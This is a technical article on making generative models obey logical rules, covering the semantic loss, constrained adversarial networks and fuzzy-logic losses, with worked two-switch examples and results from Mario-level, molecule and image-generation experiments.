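# Enforcing logical consistency in generative models with penalty terms, posterior regularisation and symbolic latent variables

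## Generative models, rules and what counts as a consistent output

A generative model is a computer program that learns a probability distribution from examples and draws new samples from it. The examples may be photographs, sentences, molecules or video game levels, and the new samples should resemble them. For many uses, the samples must also obey rules. A proposed molecule must follow the rules of chemical bonding, and a game level must have a route from start to finish. People can write down such rules and computers can check them, but models that learn only from examples often break them. Research on logical consistency aims to build these rules into the model. It is part of neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with formal logic. The main techniques are penalty terms, which penalise rule-breaking during training; posterior regularisation, which pulls the model towards a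 second distribution that obeys the rules better; and hidden variables that represent symbols or whole logic programs.

### The main kinds of model

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two neural networks against each other. The generator turns a random vector into an object. The discriminator learns to tell real objects from generated ones, while the generator learns to produce objects that the discriminator classifies as real. Sampling is fast because it takes one pass through the generator, but training is known to be unstable. The most common failure is mode collapse, in which the generator produces only a few kinds of output.

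A variational autoencoder (VAE) generates its output from hidden quantities called latent variables. An encoder maps each training example to a distribution over latent values, and a decoder reconstructs the example from a value drawn from that distribution. Training improves the reconstruction while keeping the encoder's distributions close to a simple fixed distribution, the prior. To generate a new output, the model draws a latent value from the prior and decodes it.

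Autoregressive models, such as large language models, build an output piece by piece. At each step, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece (a word or an image patch, for example) based on the pieces already in place. The probability of a whole output is the product of the step probabilities, so it is easy to compute. However, an early choice can make a rule impossible to satisfy later.

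A diffusion model trains on examples with random noise added in small steps, and learns to predict that noise. To generate a sample, it starts from pure noise and removes it step by step. A flow model instead learns a velocity field, which assigns a direction and a speed to every point in space at every moment. A random starting point becomes a finished sample by following this field. In flow matching, the usual training method, the network learns the velocity along straight lines from noise to training examples.

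### Rules, and an example with two switches

Logic deals with statements that are true or false, so the output must first be described in yes-or-no features. In *Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks*, Di Liello, Ardino and colleagues (2020) use a function to extract a list of binary features from each object. They write the rule as one Boolean formula, which combines these features using "and", "or" and "not". Their rule for pipes in *Super Mario Bros* levels joins many small implications, for example that a top-left pipe tile must have a left body tile directly below it. A sample is valid if the formula is true. Papers in the field mostly call such rules "constraints".

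A small example has two switches, A and B, the rule "exactly one of A and B is on", and a generative model that independently turns A on with probability 0.7 and B on with probability 0.6. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) gives the general formula for such a model. The probability of an outcome is the product of *p* for each variable that is on and 1 − *p* for each variable that is off, where *p* is the probability that the variable is on.

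| Outcome | Probability | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | holds |
| B only | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | holds |
| Both | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | broken |
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | broken |

The total probability of the outcomes that satisfy the rule, called the valid mass, is 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46. More than half of the samples break the rule, and the most likely outcome is invalid.

### What "satisfies the rule" can mean

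The phrase "consistent output" covers claims of different strengths. The weakest concerns an average over many outputs. Suppose the rule is that exactly one of two switches must be on. If each comes on independently with probability 0.5, the average number on is exactly one, but half of the samples are invalid. A claim about probability is stronger. *Primal-Dual Flow Matching for Sample-Wise Constrained Generation* (Huan, Lu and Aeron, 2026) lets the user choose a target rate b and requires that a sample be valid with probability at least b. The strongest claim covers every sample. A hard constraint is a rule that every output satisfies by construction, while a soft constraint is one that the model is encouraged to satisfy, with no guarantee for any single sample. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (2026) makes the same distinction and adds that soft constraints are often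 easier to optimise.

Di Liello and colleagues call their requirements "hard" because an invalid molecule is useless, but their own method, which adds a penalty for invalid outputs to a GAN, is soft. They warn that its outputs satisfy the constraints only "in expectation" and that anyone with a safety-critical application should check each one before use.

The experiments repeatedly use three measures. Validity is the share of samples that satisfy the rule, novelty is the share of valid samples that do not appear in the training data, and uniqueness is the share of valid samples that are not repeats of one another. A model can have high validity and still produce mostly repeats. Di Liello and colleagues quote results for MolGAN, a GAN for small molecules, with 97.4% validity and 2.4% uniqueness. High validity can also hide subtler problems. *Generate in the Chart, Not on the Boundary* (2026)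 describes a corrective layer for tables of scientific data, where a typical rule is that one quantity must exceed another. The layer pushed nearly every sample to the edge of the rule, leaving almost no margin between the two quantities, yet validity was 100% and each column on its own still matched the real data.

One therefore needs a measure of how far a distribution has drifted, and the usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions q and p,

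KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln( q(x) / p(x) ),

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when q and p agree, and its value depends on their order. Let p be the two-switch model, and let q be what remains after one throws away the invalid outcomes and rescales the rest: A only with probability 0.28/0.46 ≈ 0.61, B only with 0.39. Both surviving outcomes have become more likely by the same factor, 1/0.46, so KL(q ‖ p) = ln(1/0.46) ≈ 0.78 nats. In the other order the answer is infinite, because p puts 0.54 of its mass on outcomes that have probability zero under q.

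### Why examples do not teach the rule

Several groups have found that generative models often break a rule even when every training example obeys it. Huan and colleagues trained a flow model on patches of a simulated chaotic wave, all of them exact solutions of the governing equation. Only 14.19% of the generated patches followed the equation within the permitted error. In *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, Li, Sahu and colleagues (2025) adjusted images so that all had the same total brightness. Three kinds of VAE, working on handwritten digits, broke this rule in 29% to 38% of their reconstructions, and diffusion models trained on four sets of photographs broke it at least 99.9% of the time.

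An exact sum is hard for a model with continuous outputs to produce, so these tests are strict. *Can Diffusion Models Learn Hidden Inter-Feature Rules Behind Images?* (Han, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguished rough rules from exact ones. Its training images showed a sun, a pole and the pole's shadow, which was always on the side away from the sun and always of the geometrically correct length. Of 2,000 generated images, about 30% lacked one of these elements. One image put the shadow on the wrong side, and only ten came within 1% of the correct proportions. The models had learned where the shadow falls but not its exact length, and larger training sets, higher resolution and newer architectures did not change this pattern.

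Generative models produce invalid outputs partly because of their training objective. Training by likelihood minimises KL(data ‖ model), and in this order the divergence rises only slightly when the model gives invalid outputs a small probability. If all the data are valid and a model matches them perfectly except for placing 1% of its mass on invalid outputs, the divergence is ln(1/0.99), about 0.01 nats, which is easily lost among the model's other errors. *Logic-Guided Vector Fields for Constrained Generative Modeling* (2026) points out that flow models can also carry probability through forbidden regions on the path from noise to sample, even when the target distribution lies wholly inside the permitted region.

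The number of examples matters too. Di Liello and colleagues note that the VC dimension of unrestricted Boolean formulas, a standard measure of how many examples it takes to learn one of a class of rules, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Their plain GANs fit that picture, at least loosely. With 1,404 training windows cut from seven Mario levels, 47.6% of the generated levels had well-formed pipes. With windows from a single difficult level, 123 in one case and 122 in the other, an automatic player could finish only 9.8% and 13.0% of the results. (Playability is also a harder rule than pipe shape, so the sample size cannot take all the blame.)

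Real data often include examples that break the rule. The original theory of GANs proves that, with unlimited data and networks of unlimited flexibility, the generator reproduces the data distribution exactly. Di Liello and colleagues state as a corollary that if this distribution includes invalid objects, the ideal generator must give them non-zero probability. Better training does not help, because the model is trained to copy the errors. The same holds for any method whose best solution is the data distribution.

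Huan and colleagues found that discarding invalid training examples helped but did not make the models obey the rule reliably. In a toy problem in the plane, about 96% of the training points were valid, and a flow model trained on all of them produced 96.37% valid samples. Discarding the invalid points raised this to 98.74%, still short of the 99.5% target. In the wave problem, they degraded the data until only 39.47% of the patches passed the validity check. Training on all the patches gave 9.82% valid samples, and training on only the valid patches gave 33.24%. However, discarding the invalid patches shrank the training set by about 60%, and the samples matched the clean data less well on both of the statistics they compared.

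### The problem in current image generators

These models were small, but a benchmark of October 2026 suggests that scale has not since solved the problem. *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) tested text-to-image systems on scenes of three to nine simple solids in eight colours, three shapes and two materials, spread over four regions. Its 71 templates fall into nine classes and range from "there is a red object" to rules that compare two counts or require every cube to have a sphere behind it. A logic solver determined whether any scene could satisfy each rule, and a program turned the rule into English. Of the 509 resulting prompts, 405 had a solution and 104 were contradictory. The rule "all blue objects are cylinders" is trivially true of a picture with nothing blue in it, so each rule of this kind also requires at least one object it applies to, in this case a blue one.

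Two of the authors marked the objects in all 3,887 generated images without seeing the prompts, and the solver then checked their record against the rule. The share of images that passed was as follows.

| System | One constraint | Three constraints | Six constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 84.8% | 48.0% | 20.0% |
| GPT-Image-2 (autoregressive) | 57.7% | 20.0% | 0% |
| FLUX.1-dev (flow) | 3.1% | 0% | 0% |
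| Qwen-Image (diffusion) | 1.7% | 0% | 0% |

Google has not published enough about Gemini's image generator to place it in one of the families. The two open models, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image, did this badly even after extra training on scenes of the same type, though about half of Qwen-Image's pictures for single-constraint prompts contained deformed objects, which is as much a drawing problem as a logical one. Counting errors also account for many of the failures. Every prompt also specified the number of objects, and when Abraham and colleagues ignored that number, GPT-Image-2's score on single constraints rose from 58% to 83% and Gemini's from 85% to 89%.

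Abraham and colleagues interpret the fall in performance from one constraint to six as a sign that the systems need explicit reasoning to arrange the objects. The figures are also close to what independent errors would produce. A system that satisfies each constraint independently 84.8% of the time would satisfy three together about 61% of the time and six about 37%. For GPT-Image-2, the same calculation gives 19% and 4%. Gemini did somewhat worse than this calculation predicts, and GPT-Image-2 did about as predicted. The comparison is rough because each of the higher levels had only 25 prompts with a solution, so each prompt is worth four percentage points. The two proprietary systems also ran at low-cost settings, and each prompt got a single attempt. Higher quality settings or several attempts might well raise the scores, but they would not make the prompt a hard constraint. None of the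 systems handled contradictory requests reliably. Gemini returned the empty scene that the instructions called for in 23% of such cases, and the others almost never did.

### Where a rule can enter

There are three ways to apply the rule to the two switches. The first is to add a penalty to the training loss that grows with the probability the model puts on invalid outcomes, here 0.54. Constrained adversarial networks, the method of Di Liello and colleagues, do this for GANs. The second is to train the model towards an auxiliary distribution that satisfies the rule, such as the 0.61 and 0.39 computed above. The third is to build the rule into the latent variables, so that the model first draws a symbol for "A" or "B" and then sets the switches from it. All three change what the model learns, and sampling afterwards takes about as much computation as before.

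The rule can also be enforced during sampling, which can leave the trained model unchanged. The simplest method draws samples until one satisfies the rule, which for the switches takes 1/0.46, or about 2.2, attempts on average. More complex methods steer each step of a diffusion or flow model towards valid outputs, which adds computation to every sample. Finally, the rule can be built into the output layer, the final stage of the network, so that it cannot produce "both" or "neither".

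## Penalising the probability of invalid outputs: the semantic loss

The most direct way to penalise rule-breaking is to measure how much probability the model gives to invalid outputs. The semantic loss is the negative logarithm of the valid mass, which is the total probability of the outcomes that satisfy the rule. It is zero when every possible output is valid and grows without limit as the valid mass approaches zero. For the two switches, the valid mass is 0.46 and the loss is −ln 0.46 ≈ 0.78. This equals the KL divergence worked out earlier between the two-switch model and its valid part (0.61 for "A only", 0.39 for "B only"), and the same equality holds for every model and every rule.

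### Definition

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced the loss for networks that output one probability for each yes-or-no feature. If p_i is the probability that feature i is on, then

semantic loss = −ln Σ ( Π p_i × Π (1 − p_j) ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes that satisfy the rule, i over the features that are on in that outcome and j over those that are off. Training minimises the network's usual loss plus λ times the semantic loss, where λ is the penalty weight.

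Many functions decrease as a model obeys a rule better, so Xu and colleagues set out conditions that a sensible loss should meet. Making a rule stricter should never lower the loss. An output that satisfies the rule with certainty should have zero loss. If the rule only fixes the value of one feature, the loss should reduce to −ln p, the ordinary training loss for a labelled example. They proved that the semantic loss is the only function, up to a constant factor, that meets these and a few further conditions. Two logically equivalent ways of writing a rule therefore always give the same loss, which is not true of the fuzzy-logic losses in the next section.

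Their experiments used networks that predict an answer from an input. In one, a network trained on about 960 examples had to mark the edges of the shortest path between two points on a 4-by-4 grid with some edges missing. Adding the semantic loss raised the share of answers that were paths between the right points from 7.0% to 69.9%, and the share that were completely correct from 5.6% to 28.5%. Accuracy on single edges fell from 85.9% to 83.1%.

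### Computing the valid mass

With two switches, the sum has two terms, but n yes-or-no features have 2ⁿ combinations to check. A 9×9 Sudoku grid has 9⁸¹ possible fillings, of which about 6.67 × 10²¹ are valid. Adding up the probabilities of all assignments that satisfy a formula is called weighted model counting. It is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows an efficient method that works for every formula.

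The usual remedy is knowledge compilation. Before training starts, a program rewrites the formula as a circuit of AND and OR gates, with the features and their negations as inputs. If the circuit has the right form, replacing each AND with multiplication and each OR with addition lets it compute the valid mass.

People usually write "exactly one switch is on" as (A or B) and (not A or not B). If A has probability 0.7 and B has probability 0.6, replacing each OR with addition and each AND with multiplication gives (0.7 + 0.6) × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.91, about twice the true value. The additions are wrong because the inputs of each OR can be true together. The multiplication is wrong because both brackets involve the same two switches and are therefore not independent. In a usable circuit, the inputs of an OR gate can never be true together and the inputs of an AND gate never share a variable. Ahmed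 and colleagues call these properties determinism and decomposability, and add a third, smoothness, which requires all inputs of an OR gate to involve the same variables. The equivalent formula (A and not B) or (not A and B) has all three properties, and it gives the correct value, 0.28 + 0.18 = 0.46.

Compilation also saves work by reusing intermediate results. For "exactly one of n switches is on", the circuit can take the switches in order and keep two running totals, the probability that none has been on so far and the probability that exactly one has. After A, the totals are 0.3 and 0.7. After B, they are 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.46. Each further switch adds one similar step. The direct formula for this rule needs on the order of n² operations, and Xu and colleagues note that automated reasoning cuts this to the order of n. A second pass through the circuit, from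 output back to inputs, gives the gradient, also in time proportional to the circuit's size.

The size of the circuit depends on how much information about the features already processed is needed to handle the rest. For the switches, two numbers are enough. In Sudoku, the digits allowed in a late cell depend on exactly which digits are in many earlier ones, so the number of cases to distinguish grows very quickly. In the worst case, the circuit grows exponentially with the rule's treewidth, a measure from graph theory of how tightly the rule ties its variables together. Mashkova, Mohammedsaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic learning over OWL 2 DL via consequence-based compilation to differentiable circuits*, encountered this limit with a published set of logical definitions for pizzas and their toppings. Their program could write out the rules for one pizza in under a second,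 but the circuit did not fit in memory. A reduced version with three toppings needed more than 22 gigabytes, so they trained on a fragment with two.

*Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) reports that no existing compiler can build a circuit of manageable size for 9×9 Sudoku. Researchers approximate the probability in such cases, most commonly by computing the probability of each small rule separately and multiplying the results, as if the rules were independent. For the switches, this gives 0.88 (at least one on) times 0.58 (not both on), or 0.51 instead of 0.46. Sudoku has 810 such pairwise rules, and the error there can be arbitrarily large. The paper's method keeps the dependencies between the rules and compresses the intermediate results into chains of small matrices, known as tensor trains. Across six tasks, its estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than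 earlier ones, and networks trained with them learned better where the rules depend strongly on one another.

When a circuit does fit, it needs to be compiled only once and can then be evaluated thousands of times during training. Each evaluation can still be slow because the standard software processes the circuit one gate at a time. *KLay* (2024) presents a method for speeding up evaluation, based on the observation that such circuits are poorly suited to the parallel arithmetic used to run neural networks.

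### Why the loss alone favours one valid answer

The semantic loss depends only on the total probability of valid outcomes, not on how that probability is divided among them. In the two-switch example, minimising it therefore fails to preserve the 61:39 mix. If a and b are the probabilities that A and B are on, the valid mass is W = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b, and the slope of the loss is (2b − 1)/W with respect to a and (2a − 1)/W with respect to b. At a = 0.7 and b = 0.6 the slopes are 0.43 and 0.87, so gradient descent lowers both probabilities, and b falls about twice as fast. When b reaches 0.5, a is about 0.67. After that the slope for a is negative, so a rises while b keeps falling, and the model ends at "A only" with probability 1. If B had started ahead, the model would have ended at "B only".

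No other training method could eliminate the invalid outcomes in this model and preserve the mix of valid ones. If the switches are independent, the probability of "A only" times that of "B only" equals the probability of "both" times that of "neither", because both products are a(1 − a)b(1 − b). In the example, 0.42 × 0.12 = 0.28 × 0.18. If the invalid outcomes have probability zero, one of the valid outcomes must therefore have probability zero too. The best independent fit to data with a 61:39 mix sets a to 0.61 and b to 0.39, which makes only 52% of the samples valid.

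van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, proved the general version. A model with independent features reaches zero semantic loss only by fixing some features at 0 or 1, and the fixed values must guarantee the rule on their own, whatever the other features do. The looser the rule, the more freedom is left. If a traffic light must not show red and green together, switching red off for good satisfies the rule and leaves green free to vary, but the model can then never show red.

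For a classifier, this drift towards a single answer is useful because each input has one correct class. Xu and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits with only 100 labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. Applying the rule "exactly one class is true" to the unlabelled images raised accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%, largely by forcing the network to commit to one class. Ahmed and colleagues added a term that rewards confidence in one valid answer over the others, which raised the share of valid paths on the grid task from 69.9% to 91.6%. In a generator, the same term would directly reduce the variety of outputs.

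Researchers dispute how much the drift matters in practice. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, argue that it comes from using only half of the loss. In their experiment, two images of digits stood for the two lamps of a traffic light, and the only label was whether the pair obeyed the rule. When the training set also included pairs that broke the rule, with a matching loss term, the networks learned to read both lamps correctly. Without such pairs, they answered "both off" for every input. van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, replied that the traffic-light task has only one consistent reading. They chose a task with two, in which pairs of digits, each 0 or 1, are labelled only by whether they differ. In 11 of 20 runs, the networks read every 0 as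 a 1 and every 1 as a 0, with high confidence.

Both sides are discussing networks that interpret an input, where only one interpretation is correct. A generative model has to keep probability on several valid outputs, and the product identity rules that out for independent features whichever loss is used. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires are right that the semantic loss normally accompanies another loss, which can preserve the mix of valid outputs, but only if the model is flexible enough to represent it. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) points out that independence is a modelling choice and that many neuro-symbolic systems do without it.

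Flexibility alone does not remove the drift. A model that stores a separate probability for each of the four outcomes can represent the 61:39 mix with zero semantic loss, but if the semantic loss is the only training signal, each gradient step still widens the gap between the likelier valid outcome and the other. Faronius and Zuidberg Dos Martires observed this effect in experiments with such models.

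### How a random input restores variety

For outputs made of discrete parts, a GAN's generator turns a random vector z into a probability for each feature. The features are independent once z is fixed, but they need not be independent overall. Suppose the generator sets A on and B off for 61% of the random vectors, and A off and B on for the other 39%. Every sample is then valid, and the generator still produces both outputs in these proportions. The overall probability of a valid output is the average over z of the probability for each z, which is 1 here, so the semantic loss is zero.

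The loss would also be zero at 100:0 or 50:50, so something else has to set the proportions. In a GAN the discriminator does this, and the result depends on how well the adversarial training works. On a task where the same images had several valid readings, Mashkova and colleagues found that a single independent model collapsed onto one reading. A learned mixture of independent models could in principle represent all the readings in the right proportions, but it still got the proportions wrong. The researchers got the right proportions only when they used the compiled circuit to list the valid readings, assigned one to each component of the mixture, and trained only the mixture weights.

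The random input also makes the loss harder to calculate. For a given z the circuit computes the valid mass exactly, but training can only average over a limited batch of random vectors, and the logarithm of a batch average is a biased estimate of the true loss. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Di Liello and colleagues asked whether the loss estimates were biased and whether their variance increased, and wrote after the authors' reply that this question remained unanswered.

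### Constrained adversarial networks

Di Liello and colleagues brought the semantic loss to GANs in 2020, in the constrained adversarial network (CAN). They started from an ideal discriminator that rejects every invalid object. Its probability that an object is real equals that of the ordinary discriminator D if the object is valid, and zero if it is not. They inserted this aggregate discriminator into a GAN objective that the discriminator maximises and the generator minimises:

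E_real[ ln D(x) ] − E_generated[ ln D(x) ],

where E stands for an average over real or generated objects. The change adds one term that matters to the generator, −E_generated[ ln 1(x is valid) ], in which 1(…) equals 1 for a valid object and 0 for an invalid one. Since ln 1 is zero and ln 0 is minus infinity, this term is zero for a generator that never breaks the rule and infinite for one that breaks it once in a billion samples. An infinite penalty gives training no sense of direction.

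A CAN instead takes the average first and then the logarithm, which gives the semantic loss, −ln E_generated[ 1(x is valid) ]. By Jensen's inequality, this is a lower bound on the ideal penalty. For the two switches, the ideal penalty is infinite and the bound is 0.78. A CAN multiplies the bound by λ and adds it to the GAN objective. The derivation motivates the method more than it describes the code, because the experiments added the loss to other forms of the GAN objective, including the Wasserstein version for the Mario levels.

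The paper also states that a CAN gives invalid objects zero probability even if some of the training examples are invalid. The argument assumes unlimited data and network flexibility, training that reaches the global optimum, and a penalty weight that grows without bound. The last assumption is essential when the data contain invalid examples, because the two parts of the objective then conflict. For example, if a tenth of the data is invalid and λ = 0.2, the optimal generator under the original GAN objective still gives invalid outputs a probability of about 7%. One NeurIPS reviewer called the theoretical results immediate, and another pointed out that no experiment tested the claim about noisy data.

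CANs also let users turn rules on and off after training. The generator receives extra input bits c₁, …, c_k along with its random vector, and the semantic loss enforces "cᵢ is 1 if and only if rule i holds" for each bit. A user who wants rule 3 sets c₃ to 1. With the two switches, one could require that exactly one is on and that c equals the state of A. The loss is then zero only if c = 1 always gives "A only" and c = 0 always gives "B only". If c is 1 in 61% of training draws, to match the data, satisfying the rule also reproduces the original mix. Because each outcome is tied to a value of c, the generator cannot drop "B only" without incurring a penalty. However, the modeller has to know in advance which kinds of variety to protect.

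### Mario levels and the vanishing pipes

The clearest test used pipes in *Super Mario Bros*. A pipe consists of a top-left and a top-right tile above one or more pairs of body tiles. A single formula covering every arrangement of pipes in a level of 14 by 28 tiles would be enormous, so the team applied a small rule to a window of two by two tiles sliding across the level. Di Liello, Ardino and colleagues (2020) give the rule in *Supplementary Material for Efficient Generation of Structured Objects with Constrained Adversarial Networks*. It has six parts plus the condition that each position holds exactly one kind of tile. For example, a top-left tile needs a top-right tile beside it, and a left body tile needs a top-left tile or another left body tile above it.

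All six parts have the form "if this tile is here, that tile must be there", so a level without pipes satisfies them all. With a large λ, the generator stopped drawing pipes or always drew them in the same places. This is an example of shortcut satisfaction, in which a model meets a rule in an unintended way. In a simplified case, let t be the probability of a pipe top at some position and b the probability of a body tile below it. The semantic loss for "a top needs a body below it" is −ln(1 − t(1 − b)). The pressure to remove the top is proportional to 1 − b, and the pressure to add the body is proportional to t. A generator that has barely begun to draw pipes might have t = 0.1 and b = 0.05, which makes the pressure to remove the top 9.5 times as strong as the pressure to add the body. Once it draws rough pipes, with t = 0.9 and b = 0.7, the pressure to add the body is three times as strong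 as the pressure to remove the top.

Di Liello and colleagues therefore trained an ordinary GAN for the first 5,000 of 12,000 epochs (passes through the training data), then added the semantic loss and raised λ steadily from zero to 0.2. They tuned the final value by hand, choosing the highest λ at which the levels still had at least 80% as many pipe tiles as the ordinary GAN's.

| | Plain GAN | CAN |
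|---|---|---|
| Levels with only well-formed pipes | 47.6% ± 8.3 | 83.2% ± 4.8 |
| Pipe tiles per level | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Average difference between two generated levels | 0.0115 | 0.0110 |
| Training time | 1 h 12 min | 2 h 2 min |

The CAN levels kept 82% of the pipe tiles, but this mostly reflects the 80% threshold used to choose λ. Fewer pipes also mean fewer chances for error. If malformed pipes occurred independently, cutting pipes by 18% would by itself raise validity from 47.6% to about 54%, so most of the improvement must come from better-formed pipes. The measure of variety hardly changed, but it compares whole levels, in which pipes are a small part, so it could easily stay the same even if the generator put its pipes in fewer places.

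### Playable levels

The rule that a player must be able to get from the left edge of a level to the right is much harder to enforce, because a formula for it would have to cover every route through the level, and no compiler could handle it. Di Liello and colleagues instead trained a separate neural network to predict which tiles a player can reach, using data from an automatic player based on the A* search algorithm. The network was right more than 94% of the time. They applied the semantic loss to its predictions, so the rule became a simple statement about them. Each GAN trained on a single level, and the penalty began at epoch 5,000 of 15,000, with λ = 0.01.

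They compared the result with an existing method that leaves the GAN unchanged. For each new level, that method uses an evolutionary search called CMA-ES to look for a random vector from which the GAN generates a level the automatic player can finish. The table shows how many of 1,000 levels from each method the automatic player could finish.

| Training level | Plain GAN | GAN + evolutionary search | CAN |
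|---|---|---|---|
| World 1-3 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 71.6% |
| World 3-3 | 13.0% | 64.2% | 62.3% |
| Time per generated level | about 40 ms | about 22 min | about 40 ms |

Training a CAN took 16 to 19 minutes longer than training a plain GAN, not counting the preparation of the reachability network. The CAN then produced playable levels tens of thousands of times faster than evolutionary search, but evolutionary search is slow. A faster baseline, which Di Liello and colleagues did not include, is to draw levels from the plain GAN until one is playable. At 9.8% validity, this takes about ten attempts, or 0.4 seconds of generation, plus a run of the automatic player on each attempt. A CAN would need 1.4 attempts on average, so its advantage over this baseline would be a factor of seven. Di Liello and colleagues found no visible loss of quality in the playable levels, but they reported no measure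 of variety for this experiment. Variety is a particular concern because each GAN saw only about 120 overlapping windows of one level.

The reachability network also weakens the guarantee. The semantic loss is exact only with respect to that network's predictions, so it rewards the generator for any level that the network misclassifies as passable. Over a quarter of the CAN levels failed the automatic player's test, and the paper does not report how many of these the network had misclassified.

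### Molecules

The third experiment added switchable rules to MolGAN, the GAN for small molecules. MolGAN's reward network pushes the generator towards molecules that resemble drugs, are easy to synthesise and dissolve well, which tends to make it produce the same few molecules repeatedly. The team trained on 5,000 molecules with at most nine atoms each and added four inputs, one each for carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and fluorine. The semantic loss tied each input to the presence of its element. The semantic loss had a weight of 0.9 and the adversarial loss 0.1. Both models stopped training when uniqueness within a batch fell below 20%.

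With the semantic loss, all three chemical scores improved. Drug-likeness rose from 47.0 to 51.8, ease of synthesis from 84.0 to 90.7 and solubility from 65.0 to 73.6. Validity fell slightly, from 97.4% to 96.6%. Several NeurIPS reviewers objected to this drop, since validity was the main benefit claimed for the method. But the logical rule concerned only which elements appear and left chemical validity to the reward network, so there was little reason to expect validity to rise.

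The evidence on variety is weaker than the paper suggests. Di Liello and colleagues report that the extra inputs slowed the fall in uniqueness, which allowed longer training and led to more diverse molecules. Their diversity score rose from 91.0 to 98.8, but it measures how much the samples differ from the training data, so a generator that repeats a few unusual molecules can score well. Uniqueness at the end was 2.5%, against 2.4% without the semantic loss. Only about 120 of the 5,000 sampled molecules were distinct. The paper also does not report how often a molecule contained the elements specified by its inputs, so it is unclear whether the inputs switched the rules on and off as intended.

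## Penalising low truth degrees: fuzzy logic losses

The semantic loss depends on the total probability of the valid outcomes, which for many rules takes too long to compute. Fuzzy logic avoids this calculation by replacing true and false with truth degrees, numbers from 0 (completely false) to 1 (completely true), and turning "and", "or" and "not" into arithmetic on those numbers. Evaluating the formula once then gives the rule's score, however many outcomes satisfy it. The training loss is usually 1 minus the score, or the negative logarithm of the score. The drawback is that logically equivalent ways of writing a rule can give different scores.

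### Arithmetic in place of logic

The fuzzy "not" of a truth degree a is normally 1 − a. The other connectives come in several families, which van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020) compared as training signals in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*. The table shows three of these families, with "a implies b" read as "not a, or b". The last two columns score two versions of the two-switch rule when A has truth degree 0.7 and B has 0.6. Version 1 is "at least one is on, and not both are on". Version 2 is "A is on and B is off, or A is off and B is on".

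| Family | a and b | a or b | a implies b | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Łukasiewicz | max(a + b − 1, 0) | min(a + b, 1) | min(1 − a + b, 1) | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Product | ab | a + b − ab | 1 − a + ab | 0.51 | 0.41 |

Product logic treats every pair of statements as independent, so version 1 scores 0.88 × 0.58 = 0.51, the same as the approximation in the previous section. In version 2 the two cases score 0.28 and 0.18, and the "or" gives 0.28 + 0.18 − 0.28 × 0.18 = 0.41. The true probability is 0.46, but the "or" subtracts an overlap between two cases that can never occur together. For the same reason, "A is on or A is off" scores 0.79 instead of 1.

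The wording also changes the training signal. Raising the score lowers both truth degrees, but B falls 1.5 times as fast as A under version 1, 3.4 times as fast under version 2, and twice as fast under the true probability. Both versions reach 1 only when one switch is certainly on and the other certainly off, so when the features are independent, they push the model towards a single valid answer, as the semantic loss does.

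The Gödel scores agree here, but their gradient is nonzero for only one input at a time, in this case B. The Łukasiewicz "and" has a zero gradient on half of all possible inputs. Product logic is a common compromise, and *NeSySpec* (2026), a system for auditing aircraft specifications, uses it.

For a single implication between two independent features, the product score 1 − a + ab is the probability that the rule holds. Training on it therefore creates the same pressures that made the pipes vanish from the Mario levels. van Krieken and colleagues use the example "all ravens are black". A model that labels a bird as a white raven can fix the contradiction by changing the label to black or to not a raven. They argue that for a classifier the second fix is often right, because most non-black things are not ravens. For a generator, the second fix means drawing fewer ravens.

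### "For all" and "there exists" as averages

A rule for a generative model usually covers every sample, and a program cannot check every output the model could produce. It scores a batch instead and combines the truth degrees a₁, …, aₙ into one number. Taking the minimum is the strictest method, but then each batch trains the model only on its worst sample. Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2020), in *Logic Tensor Networks*, use softer averages. Their framework (LTN for short) builds formulas from predicates, which are functions, often small neural networks, that assign a truth degree to a statement about an object. The quantifiers are

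for all: 1 − ( (1/n) Σ (1 − aᵢ)^p )^(1/p)

there exists: ( (1/n) Σ aᵢ^p )^(1/p)

The exponent p ≥ 1 sets the strictness. At p = 1 both formulas are the plain average, so "all" and "some" receive the same truth degree. As p grows, the first formula approaches the minimum and the second approaches the maximum. *sLTN* (2026), a software implementation of the framework, uses both with p = 2 by default, and *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) uses the same pair.

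In a batch of four samples with truth degrees 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the plain average is 0.70. With p = 2, "for all" gives 0.54 and "there exists" gives 0.78. The gradient of "for all" with respect to each truth degree aᵢ is proportional to 1 − aᵢ, so it is nine times as large for the sample at 0.1 as for each of the others.

These scores do not measure validity. At p = 1, a batch in which every sample has truth degree 0.9 scores the same as a batch with nine fully valid samples and one fully invalid one.

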